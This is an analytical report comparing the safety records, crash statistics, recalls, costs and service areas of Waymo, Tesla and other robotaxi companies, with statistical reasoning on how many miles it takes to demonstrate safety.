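One objection to Waymo's safety comparisons is that the human average includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. A sober professional in a new car would be a tougher comparison. Waymo replies that its research measures the effect of adding its cars to the roads as they are, and that nobody publishes mileage for sober drivers or for taxi drivers. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested the effect of newer cars in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than vehicles from the 2018 to 2021 model years and 92 per cent fewer than the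 whole driving population, so newer cars explain very little of the gap. It is still unknown how much of the gap sober drivers would close.

Another objection is that people don't report every crash to the police, while Waymo has to report even minor ones. In the any-injury comparison, Waymo corrects the human figure for this, using a federal estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to police. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and the reduction from 82 to about 74 per cent. Waymo doesn't make this correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries.

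A more awkward problem is that Waymo's cars often have no one inside who could be hurt, while a car driven by a person always has at least one occupant. Hubbard found that 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in California between July and September 2026 had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 per cent in the previous quarter. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Airbag crashes are down by the same 82 per cent as injury crashes, which suggests that empty seats don't explain much of the fall in injury crashes.

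Waymo's crash comparison doesn't fully account for driving conditions. It can't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages, and the cities it covers have hardly any snow. Waymo also has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, so the figures don't show how safe its cars are on the kind of road where they repeatedly drove into closed lanes. Those incidents wouldn't have counted anyway, since nothing was hit, and blocking an ambulance doesn't count unless there is a crash. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

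Most of the evidence comes from Waymo. It has published its method in peer-reviewed papers co-written by its employees, and anyone can download the data and match them with NHTSA's records. An independent team could therefore redo the whole analysis, which isn't possible with most companies' safety claims.

Separate figures from California's regulator, which include any contact, however slight, support the same conclusion. Waymo reported 201 collisions for the third quarter of 2026, down from 291, although its cars drove 18 per cent further. That is 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters on record.

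### Failures, injuries and recalls

Waymo probably disrupted traffic most on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm what the sensors detect. So many requests arrived at once that replies were slow, and cars stood in junctions waiting for them. Waymo suspended the service. It later said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, most of them without trouble.

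The lidar worked throughout and the maps were as accurate as the day before, but human help ran out. The cars use that help on ordinary days too. According to Hubbard's data, remote staff helped Waymo's cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, about once every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the number of requests grows with the fleet. The service still counts as Level 4 because remote staff advise the car while the software does the driving.

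School buses were a longer-running problem. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, but by late November 2025 the Austin school district had counted at least 19 times when Waymo's cars illegally passed one, some of them after the company had updated its software. The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. The same month, a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact.

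By the end of 2025, people had died in at least two crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles stopped at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that had stopped for a pedestrian, and another vehicle then hit the rider. Waymo's total of three serious crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, probably includes these two.

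Recalls give the best view of what goes wrong in the software. A recall of a self-driving car is less drastic than it sounds, because it is usually an update that the company sends over the air, often before it files the paperwork. The table sorts Waymo's recalls by cause, as the company described it.

| Filed | What the cars did | What was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Two cars hit the same pickup, which a tow truck was pulling at an odd angle | Prediction of how the pickup would move |
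| June 2024 | One hit a telephone pole in an alley | Planning, and a road edge missing from the map |
| May 2025 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Handling of thin obstacles |
| December 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | Decision to drive on |
| May 2026 | Drove into standing water | Software slowed the cars but didn't keep them out |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | Perception, planning or both |
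| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Recognising and avoiding closures |
| November 2026 | Failed to stay stopped for people directing traffic | Probably losing sight of the person |

The June 2026 recall was Waymo's sixth in 28 months, though WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026) called it the fourth. Rivers notes that Waymo had already solved the hand-signal problem when it filed that recall.

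Levandowski thought that lidar and HD maps would reduce safety. One recall in eight involves a fault in the map, and none involves a wrong lidar measurement. The recalls give much more support to his view that software is the weak part. The first one in the list is purely a prediction error, and most of the others involve cars that probably detected the object in front of them but responded to it wrongly.

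### Others who used lidar and maps

If lidar and HD maps were enough, other companies that had them should have done as well as Waymo. Several gave up.

Argo AI, backed by Ford and Volkswagen, used lidar it had developed itself and detailed maps, and released the *Argoverse* forecasting data. It closed in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless cars at scale were "a long way off" and that the company would work on driver assistance instead, as Levandowski had advised the industry to do four years earlier.

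Cruise, owned by General Motors (GM), is the closest comparison to Waymo because it ran driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time, also using cameras, radar, lidar and maps. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, but its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about six metres. Cruise did not tell regulators plainly about the dragging. California suspended its permits within weeks. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, GM stopped funding the robotaxis and moved the work to driver assistance.

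Cruise failed partly because its software did not work out where the woman was, and partly because of how its managers treated the regulator. Better sensors would have helped with the first problem at most. Waymo stopped developing driverless trucks in 2023 to concentrate on taxis.

Other companies carried on with similar equipment:

- **Baidu**, the Chinese search company, gave 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, which put it close to Waymo's scale at the time. Its latest robotaxi costs about $28,000, lidars included.
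- **Pony.ai**, founded in California and now operating mainly in China, had more than 1,100 robotaxis at the end of 2025. It said that its newest self-driving equipment cost 70 per cent less than the previous version.
- **Zoox**, which belongs to Amazon, began free public rides in Las Vegas in September 2025 in a vehicle with no steering wheel.
- **Aurora**, which Urmson co-founded after he left Google, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with no driver in May 2025. The truck's manufacturer soon asked for a person in the driver's seat again, as an observer, and the software kept driving.

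Levandowski argued that trucks need prediction more than precise sensing. Aurora developed a lidar with a range of more than 400 metres, a distance that takes a truck over 14 seconds to cover at 62 miles an hour. That is ample time to stop for a stationary object. But the truck still has to predict whether a neighbouring car is about to cut in, so Levandowski's point applies to merging traffic.

Before 2025, every company that carried the public in driverless cars used lidar, which is some evidence that lidar made driverless taxis possible sooner. But Cruise and Waymo used similar sensors in the same city, and only Waymo still operates there. Waymo also expanded more cautiously, and its owner, Alphabet, funded it through a decade with hardly any revenue. Waymo's safety figures reflect its whole operation, including the depots, the remote staff and the decision to stay out of snow, and no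 one has run the same fleet without lidar for comparison.

### What the cars cost and whether they pay

Waymo doesn't publish the cost of its vehicles. In 2021 John Krafcik, then its chief executive, said one of its cars, with all the equipment, cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, which suggests a figure above $100,000. ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) describes the newer Ojai as more cost-effective but doesn't give a price. The Ojai has fewer sensors, and about 300 were in service in August 2026.

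In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California drove 8.2 miles per ride, 4.25 of them with the passenger aboard. As a rough estimate, a car that cost $150,000 and lasted 300,000 miles would cost 50 cents a mile, or about $4.10 a ride. A human driver, at the $1.33 a mile worked out earlier, would cost $10.90 for the same ride. Obi, an app that compares fares, found in 2025 that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about $20. That fare would cover the cost of the car, even with half its miles empty, and the lidars are a small part of that cost. Electricity, cleaning, depots, insurance and remote staff are extra, and Waymo has not said what they cost.

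The Chinese companies have said more. Baidu reported in late 2025 that its cars in Wuhan, where taxi fares are far lower than in America, were earning enough to cover their own costs. Pony.ai said the same of its newest cars in Guangzhou. Both claims were about the cars alone, and neither company had recovered its research spending.

Waymo is probably still losing a lot of money as a company. Alphabet reports Waymo's results together with those of several smaller businesses, and the group lost $4.4 billion in 2024 on revenue of $1.6 billion. Even so, Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and, according to Stumpf, arranged another $5 billion in debt in September to pay for expansion. If each new car cost $100,000, the 16,000 it wants to add by the end of 2027 would use about a third of that debt.

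## What did the camera-only and assistance-first route deliver?

Tesla and Levandowski's company, Pronto, rejected lidar and HD maps and began with products that kept a human in charge. Tesla now runs driverless taxis in Texas and Florida. Pronto gave up on highway trucks and instead automated trucks that haul rock in quarries.

### Ten billion supervised miles

Tesla's customers drive far more miles with driver assistance than any robotaxi company drives without a driver. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Needed 10 Billion Miles to Unlock True Self-Driving* (2026), they had driven 10.1 billion miles with FSD (Supervised) by May 2026, nearly 3.8 billion of them on city streets, and were adding 28.8 million a day. At that rate, they drive more miles in ten days than Waymo had driven without a driver by June 2026, though a person at the wheel is responsible for every Tesla mile. Tesla has also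 far exceeded the 100,000 Level 2 systems that Levandowski hoped to see in use.

Full autonomy took much longer than Musk promised. He had expected Tesla robotaxis with no staff aboard in 2020, but the first carried passengers in January 2026. He estimated that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of data. The fleet passed that total in May, but owners still had to watch the road in September. Electrek reported that Musk had put off unsupervised driving in customers' cars until the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest.

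Data from a volunteer-run tracker give a rough idea of how far Tesla's software was from working without a driver when the company launched its taxis. Fortune (2025) reported that volunteers testing the latest version of FSD logged a critical disengagement, meaning a problem serious enough to make them take over, about once every 340 miles. They weren't a random sample, and many of their takeovers probably didn't prevent a crash. Even so, at that rate someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to take over about 35 times, or once every ten days, which is far too often for a car with no driver. Human supervision is also difficult at that rate, because problems are rare enough for the supervisor to stop paying attention.

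Templeton had thought there was too little evidence to tell whether drivers would stay alert, but there is more now. In April 2024 NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older assistance system, after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers seemed to have played a part. Tesla had recalled two million cars the previous December to strengthen the driver warnings. In June 2026 the agency began looking into a Model 3 that hit a house in Texas and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that an assistance system was on, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe* (2026).

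### Is supervised driving safer?

Tesla said in May 2026 that cars using FSD had seven times fewer collisions than the American average, and it has since raised the claim to nine times fewer major collisions. It compares FSD with Teslas that people drive themselves, which removes differences between makes of car, and with a national crash rate estimated from government data.

Neither measures the software alone. Drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and they can switch it off before a junction they don't trust it to handle, so the hardest miles may be counted as manual driving. The supervising human also prevents some crashes that the software would have caused.

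*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a critical newsletter by Brad Munchen, uses NHTSA's crash reports. Between January and September 2026, Tesla reported 414 crashes off the highway and 536 on it in which driver assistance was on and an airbag deployed, up 186 and 160 per cent on a year earlier. City miles, which are harder, rose from 36 to 42 per cent of FSD driving over roughly the same period, and Munchen argues that crashes grew faster than mileage.

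The totals are less alarming relative to mileage. If FSD covered 28.8 million miles a day throughout those nine months, it drove about 7.9 billion miles, with one airbag crash per 8 million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have one per 620,000 miles. Much of that gap must come from highway driving, newer cars and drivers choosing when to use the system. NHTSA's count also depends on Tesla detecting its own crashes. A supervised Tesla probably crashes less than the average car, but nobody outside the company can say how much of the difference is due to FSD.

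### From monitors to empty front seats

Tesla opened its Austin taxi service in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Y cars. An employee sat in the front of each car as a safety monitor, with access to some of the controls. Tesla began offering rides without a monitor on 22 January 2026 but expanded them slowly. At first, staff followed in a chase car. In March, only one car at a time ran without a monitor, in a small part of the service area, Electrek reported. By early June, unsupervised rides covered the whole Austin geofence, according to the Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi takes a big step toward Elon Musk's ultimate vision*.

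Tesla then expanded faster, adding Dallas, Houston and Miami, and on 21 July Orlando and Tampa. This brought the driverless service to six cities in two states.

The company has announced its mileage in several different units, which makes it easy to misread.

| Date in 2026 | Miles so far | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | About 2.5 million | All paid rides, most with a human supervising |
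| 22 July | 380,000 | No human supervising in the car |
| 3 September | 1 million | No human supervising in the car |
| End of September | Nearly 2 million | No human supervising in the car |
| 18 October | 3.1 million | Tesla's first robotaxi safety report |
| 2 December | More than 10 million | "Autonomous" miles, which Tesla did not define |

In July, then, about 85 per cent of Tesla's paid robotaxi miles had involved a human supervisor. Some of those miles came from the San Francisco Bay Area, where employees drive Model Ys with FSD on some of the time, according to Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. A reader of that article suspected that the jump to a million unsupervised miles included earlier test miles in the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi, but Tesla has not said whether it did.

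The December figure is the hardest to interpret. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether it included supervised rides or testing before paid service began. If it counted only driverless miles, Tesla would have had to average about 1.1 million a week after 18 October, nearly twice its best week up to then. That is possible, because its weekly mileage had been growing by double-digit percentages. If the figure also included the roughly two million supervised paid miles from before late July, the required average would fall to about 750,000, and including the Bay Area miles since then would lower it further.

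### The Cybercab and the size of the service

The Cybercab has two doors, no steering wheel, no pedals and no lidar. Tesla launched it in Austin on 3 September 2026. By then Tesla had reportedly registered 45 Cybercabs there, about a tenth as many as its Model Y robotaxis. By early December Cybercabs were also running in Dallas, and Tesla planned to start in Miami on 10 December.

Kothari puts the whole fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles, using Robotaxi Tracker, a website that combines public data with users' reports. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimated 1,000 in October. Only some of the vehicles are on the road at any time.

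The advertised area also overstates the service riders get. EVwire reported in November that, across six cities, Tesla picked passengers up at their door in 69 per cent of that area. Until that autumn the cars also stopped at night. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, suggests that a former 11 p.m. curfew in Austin made sense for a car without lidar. But darkness can't be the whole reason, since the cars drove for several hours after sunset before the curfew began each night. Tesla has since moved to a 24-hour service.

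### Comparing Tesla with Waymo in the same week

In October Musk said that the contest with Waymo "was never a real contest". He was replying to a chart of driverless miles in Austin, where Tesla had driven 438,000 in the week ending 18 October, its best week, and Waymo averaged 406,000. Electrek's editor, Lambert (2026), noted in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that, according to the chart's caption, Waymo's figure was an average for April to June, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends.

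Tesla and Waymo can't be compared for the same week until Waymo publishes its autumn mileage. Tesla's lead in Austin was 8 per cent, so Waymo would have caught up if it had grown that much there since June. Tesla's mileage in the city had also risen 30 per cent in a single week, from about 337,000, which was well below Waymo's old average.

| Driverless miles | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Austin, per week | 438,000 (week to 18 October) | 406,000 (April to June average) |
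| All cities, per week | 558,000 (best week to 18 October) | 3.90 million (April to June average) |
| All cities, April to June | Under 380,000 | 50.7 million |

Only the last row uses the same dates for both companies. Waymo drove more than 130 times as far as Tesla that spring. By mid-October the ratio was about seven, using Waymo's old figure, so Tesla had closed much of the gap quickly. Over three-quarters of Tesla's miles were in one city.

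Kothari considers Tesla's early growth substantially faster than that of Waymo, which took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles on public roads. Those early Waymo miles were mostly tests with staff at the wheel. Waymo's driverless miles grew from 1 million in early 2023 to 22 million in June 2024. If Tesla's 10 million miles are all driverless, it went from 1 million to 10 million in three months, and Kothari's conclusion still holds.

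Tesla's supply of cars hasn't limited its robotaxi service. The company builds more than 1.5 million cars a year, so 1,300 cars is less than one day's output. Cheap hardware should have helped Tesla, since a Model Y needs no lidar to become a robotaxi.

### What the crash reports record

For most of its robotaxi service's first year, Tesla kept the written account in every robotaxi crash report it sent to NHTSA from the public by marking it as confidential business information (Fortune, 2026). Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro publish theirs. EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) found that Tesla amended a July 2025 report five months later to add that someone had gone to hospital. Tesla released 17 of the accounts in May 2026.

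Munchen counted 43 robotaxi crashes between July 2025 and September 2026. Nineteen happened with a safety monitor aboard, and two of those involved injuries. The other 24 happened without one, and one of those sent someone to hospital. He reads the rising monthly totals as a decline in safety, but comparing them with the mileage Tesla announced suggests a different conclusion.

| Period in 2026 | Crashes without a monitor | Approximate driverless miles | Miles per crash |
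|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of July | 9 | 500,000 | 55,000 |
| August | 9 | 500,000 | 55,000 |
| September | 6 | 1 million | 170,000 |

The crash rate per mile held steady and then seems to have improved. Six crashes are too few to confirm the improvement, and Tesla may still add late reports.

Early critics calculated one crash per 57,000 miles with monitors aboard, based on 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, reported this as four times the human rate. Electrek had earlier calculated nine times the human rate, and pointed out that every car carried an employee whose job was to prevent crashes.

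That is a fair criticism of Tesla, but the human figures make people look like safer drivers than they are. The figure of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles counts crashes, while Waymo's comparison used crashed vehicles, the right unit for a single fleet. Electrek's figure, which includes unreported crashes, was one per 200,000 miles. At about 1.8 vehicles per crash, that becomes one crashed vehicle per 110,000 miles. Tesla's cars with monitors would then crash about twice as often as human drivers, and its driverless cars, at one crash per 83,000 miles overall, about a third more often. Even the adjusted human figure probably misses many contacts as slight as Tesla's, one of which was with an SUV at 0.4 miles an hour.

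Waymo's California filings, which also include slight contacts, show 6 collisions per million miles in the third quarter of 2026. Tesla's driverless cars had 12 per million miles through September. The definitions differ somewhat, so Tesla's rate can only be put at about twice Waymo's.

### "Zero notable incidents"

On 22 July Elluswamy told investors that Tesla had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". He said the reported incidents involved other road users hitting a stationary Tesla. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* quotes his conclusion that "so-called experts" had been wrong to insist on lidar, radar and HD maps.

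The website Live in the Future tested the claim with the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of seeing no events when a known number is expected:

chance of no crashes = e^(−expected number)

By its benchmark, human drivers would average about 1.06 crashes over 380,000 miles, so a person would have had a 35 per cent chance of driving that far without one. Tesla would have needed nearly three times the distance to show that it was better than human drivers.

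In May, a remote operator steering a stopped Model Y out of a Houston cul-de-sac drove it into a tree stump at 2 miles an hour, according to 金融界 (2026), a Chinese financial news site. Nobody was hurt. Because the car hit a stationary object, the crash doesn't fit Elluswamy's description unless Tesla left out the stretches that people drove remotely.

Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report in October. According to DoNews (2026), a Chinese technology site, Tesla counted no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over the 3.1 million miles to 18 October, where human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes and four crashes with airbag deployments. This is much stronger evidence than the July claim. A fleet with the same injury-crash rate as those human drivers would have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of avoiding injury crashes over that distance.

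The count of zero injuries is doubtful, though. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a September report in which a driverless car in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles an hour near a work zone, and one of its two riders said they had sought medical care. Tesla filed it as a minor injury with hospital treatment. Loynds lists a Cybercab crash in Austin at 5 miles an hour that also led to hospital treatment, though a supervisor may have been aboard. Two injuries instead of nine would still favour Tesla. But the comparison also depends on how closely the human benchmark matches the streets and hours Tesla chose, which outsiders can't check as easily as they can for Waymo, whose data can be downloaded.

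Both sides have a financial stake in these arguments. Musk's trillion-dollar pay package includes targets of 1 million robotaxis and 10 million FSD subscriptions. Waymo, which criticises Tesla's approach, competes with Tesla for riders.

### When a remote human was driving

Five of the 43 crashes happened while a remote operator was driving the car, three of them after Tesla began removing its monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not go on by itself. Tesla left the remote operator out of the relevant field in two of the reports, so the operator's role appears only in the written accounts. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, covers the crash with the stump, the first that Tesla formally classified as involving a remote operator.

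The SAE International standard distinguishes remote assistance, in which a distant person advises the car, from remote driving, in which that person steers and brakes. Waymo's remote staff give advice. Munchen found no remote driver in any of the at least 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021. He accepts that Tesla's use of remote driving doesn't disqualify its cars from Level 4, but it does mean that a person, rather than the software, drives some of the miles after a car gets stuck.

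Loynds observes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but takeovers that end well don't produce crash reports. Without the total number of takeovers, five crashes are weak evidence of how dangerous remote driving is.

### Would lidar or a map have prevented any of them?

No published report or investigation has traced a Tesla robotaxi crash to the lack of lidar or an HD map. NHTSA has come closest to blaming the cameras in its reduced-visibility investigation, but that investigation concerns customers' supervised cars, not robotaxis.

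Many of the robotaxi crashes would have happened with any sensors, because other drivers ran into the Teslas in traffic or in car parks. Loynds also mentions robotaxis that hit poles and dumpsters, and a Cybercab that crossed a pavement and dropped off the kerb at 3 miles an hour. Short-range lidar could plausibly help a car avoid a pole a few centimetres away, including when a remote operator is steering by video. It could also measure the shape of a pothole, though software would still have to treat the hole as something to avoid.

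TechRadar published *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* in August 2026. Lidar had not prevented similar crashes at Waymo, which recalled its cars fifteen months earlier for hitting gates, chains and similar barriers.

In October, NHTSA opened a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, with three videos as evidence. No crash is involved, but this is the best candidate for a problem that the lack of an HD map might explain. School-zone limits often apply only at certain hours, and an HD map can store that rule, though so can an ordinary navigation map. The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

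### Pronto leaves the highway

Copilot never became the mass product Levandowski had hoped for. Federal prosecutors charged him in August 2019 with stealing Google's trade secrets. A court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any time. Pronto switched from highway trucks to trucks that haul rock on industrial sites.

In October 2022, the month Argo AI closed, Levandowski told Bloomberg Businessweek that it would be hard to find another industry that had spent so much on research and delivered so little. He guessed that the combined revenue of every robotaxi and robotruck company was closer to zero than to a million dollars. Waymo was then about to open its first driverless rides to the public in San Francisco. Levandowski was right about the industry's finances that autumn, but they turned out to be a poor guide to the next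 four years.

Pronto's quarry trucks have no human driver, so Levandowski had moved to Level 4 after all, on sites that suited his argument unusually well. A quarry operator controls who enters, the trucks repeat a short route, and the software doesn't have to predict what members of the public will do. The layout changes as digging proceeds, which would make a detailed stored map expensive to maintain. Cameras were enough for the first product, partly because the closed site removed most of the prediction problem.

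Pronto (2026) reported that its trucks had moved more than two million tons of limestone in eight months at Heidelberg Materials' quarry in Lake Bridgeport, Texas, or about 29,000 loads for a 70-ton truck. The fleet included both Caterpillar and Komatsu vehicles. Two more quarries, in Indiana and Texas, were to follow during 2026. The figures come from a company press release, which does not include an accident record.

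Levandowski also went back to using several kinds of sensor. In July 2025 Pronto bought SafeAI, which made multi-sensor systems for heavy vehicles. Pronto said it would keep its camera-only system for customers who wanted low cost and quick installation, and sell a "multi-sensor premium offering" to others. It later named the new versions VLR and VLR 360, presumably for vision, lidar and radar. The change still fits his old cost argument, because a large mining truck that runs all day without a driver can easily earn back the price of a lidar.

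In March 2026 Travis Kalanick, who had hired Levandowski at Uber, unveiled a robotics company called Atoms and said he was about to buy Pronto (Ma, 2026, *Travis Kalanick sees benefits of being in stealth mode for 8 years*). The sale went through, and Levandowski became head of mining and transport at Atoms.

Levandowski's role at Atoms is in dispute. On 6 September the *Financial Times* reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that Atoms was developing robotaxi technology under him and had held early talks about running it on Uber's network. Uber had invested $100 million in Atoms. Atoms replied that it had "no plans to enter the saturated robotaxi market", but added that Uber might use its technology for ride-hailing. Popa (2026) remarks in *Uber put $100m into the company that hired Anthony Levandowski* that the two halves of the reply "sit oddly together". Neither side has published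 anything that settles the dispute or shows which sensors such a car would carry.

### Which of the 2018 forecasts held

Levandowski forecast that Level 4 was many years away. He was wrong about the first service, which Waymo opened on a small scale to the public in Phoenix within two years. But his forecast was good for camera-only taxis, since Tesla took seven years to launch one.

He was right that Level 2 would reach ordinary drivers long before driverless cars did. It is less certain that it brought the safety benefits he expected, given the fatal Autopilot crashes and the problems with Tesla's safety comparisons.

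He also expected assisted vehicles to gain higher levels of automation over time. Waymo disputes that this works, and in August 2026 it called growing a driver-assistance system into full autonomy a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Tesla's robotaxis use a modified version of the software it sells to customers, so the progression is evidently possible inside a geofence. Copilot never reached those higher levels, and the millions of customer-owned Teslas were still Level 2 in the autumn of 2026.

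His remark that lidar only makes sense in a vehicle that drives itself has held up worst. Chinese carmakers have put lidar in millions of cars with driver assistance, and Tesla carries passengers in cars with no driver and no lidar.

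## Is a geofence a sign of weakness or a way of proving safety?

Tesla's driverless taxis have no lidar and, according to the company, don't need HD maps, but they stay inside declared service areas as Waymo's do. Tesla's customers use a supervised version of much the same software on roads across the United States. So the boundary seems to mark where a company is prepared to remove the human driver, not simply where the car can drive. That decision depends on more than sensors and maps.

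### What sets the boundary

Waymo's cars won't plan a route beyond the HD map, so the map limits where they can operate. It is probably not the tightest limit in a busy city, where a survey adds only a few cents to the cost of each mile. Waymo also justifies its maps as much by their role in proving safety as by their role in driving. It says they give its validation a head start, so that it can offer riders a driverless car from the first trip.

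Musk, too, called "rigorous validation" the limiting factor on Tesla's April 2026 earnings call (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). He expected to release unsupervised driving to customers one area at a time, because some places have a confusing junction, bad road markings or difficult weather. In October, Tesla promised that release for 2027, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). Musk also gave a commercial reason for caution on the July call, saying that injuring even one person would make headlines worldwide and that regulators would immediately clamp down (AllMind transcript).

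Later in the April call, Musk said instead that the biggest limit was "the car being scared to move", which he considered a matter of convenience. Some cars would not cross railway lines, and others waited at a red light that never changed. In Austin, about a dozen robotaxis queued in a left-turn lane behind a bus that a Waymo had hit. Even if a stuck car hurts nobody, somebody has to free it, so before a company opens an area it needs remote staff and people close enough to fetch the car.

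A large geofence can mean little if few cars operate inside it. Tesla's Austin zone grew from 20 square miles to about 245 in less than a year, according to Electrek's *Tesla launches 'Robotaxi' in Houston and Dallas with tiny geofences* (2026). But Electrek's *Tesla maps a tiny Robotaxi zone in Miami* reported in July that only about 20 cars were running in Austin, or roughly one for every 12 square miles. Waymo has more than two cars for every square mile it serves. No Tesla was available in over a quarter of checks on the Austin service.

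Tesla's geofence in Houston shows that a published boundary can be a poor guide to the service inside it. Tesla opened there in April with two cars in about 24 square miles of suburbs, and Axios could not establish why it had avoided the city centre (*Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch*, 2026). In October, Tesla redrew the zone in the shape of a rocket, with 34 cars to cover it, according to Lambert's *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (2026). That shape is unlikely to follow any technical limit closely.

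Ethan McKanna, who runs Robotaxi Tracker and worked at Tesla in the summer of 2026, tried Tesla's new Houston zone. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’*, reports that the app refused a downtown pickup well inside the mapped boundary and quoted about 40 minutes for a two-block trip. McKanna said that other operators' maps also include places they don't serve, but that Houston's was the worst he had seen.

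Sensors affect the hours and weather in which a car can operate more than they affect where it can drive. Waymo has little experience of snow, and Tesla's cars used to stop running at night. The law directly sets some of the limits on location. Kothari, in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, attributes Tesla's concentration in Texas and Florida to lighter regulation there. In the San Francisco Bay Area, California's rules require a driver in Tesla's cars. Federal rules could limit the Cybercab nationwide. 苏 (2026), writing in Chinese for Tencent News, reports that NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified the vehicle to federal safety standards.

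Some of the preparation is coordination with the city rather than technical or legal work. Before Tesla's Austin launch, Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo and Zoox contact city officials before they begin mapping, and that Zoox trains local emergency crews before it tests in a new market. Firefighters need to know how to move a driverless car regardless of which sensors it uses.

Of these limits, the need for safety evidence best explains why Tesla restricts its driverless taxis to a few cities while supervised cars with similar software drive almost anywhere. The others explain why one city gets service before another, or why the service area ends where it does.

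### How many miles it takes

The Poisson formula that Live in the Future applied to Tesla's July claim also gives an upper limit on a fleet's true death rate. At a rate of F deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−n × F), which falls to 5 per cent when n × F is about 3. That gives a simple rule:

95 per cent upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 / n

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. They took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Waymo's fleet now covers that distance in about 16 months.

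Injury crashes are far more common, so the same distance provides much more evidence about them. The table uses Waymo's estimate that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Each row assumes a perfect record.

| Miles with no such event | Highest death rate still plausible | Highest injury-crash rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 275 times the human rate | 80% of the human rate |
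| 10 million | 27 times the human rate | 8% of the human rate |
| 270 million | About the human rate | 0.3% of the human rate |

A million miles therefore shows almost nothing about deaths. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) acknowledged that the number was not a meaningful measure of progress without context. Even if all of Tesla's 10 million "autonomous" miles had been driverless and nobody had died, the record would be compatible with a death rate 27 times that of human drivers. Susan Paddock told Fortune (2016) that 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety. She was right about deaths, but too pessimistic about injuries if the fleet is much safer than human drivers.

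The choice of human benchmark can reverse a result. Kalra and Paddock used 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about a fifth of the human rate Waymo uses. Their figure covers all American roads and leaves out unreported injuries, while Waymo's covers city streets and corrects for them. A million miles without an injury would rule out an injury rate as high as the human one under Waymo's benchmark, but under Kalra and Paddock's the rate could still be almost four times the human one.

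Driverless Future, a commentary site, objected that the RAND researchers should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. That would add about 9 per cent to the required distance. The site also calculated that 67 million miles would be enough at 50 per cent confidence, a standard that carmakers sometimes use for components but that few people would accept for a whole car.

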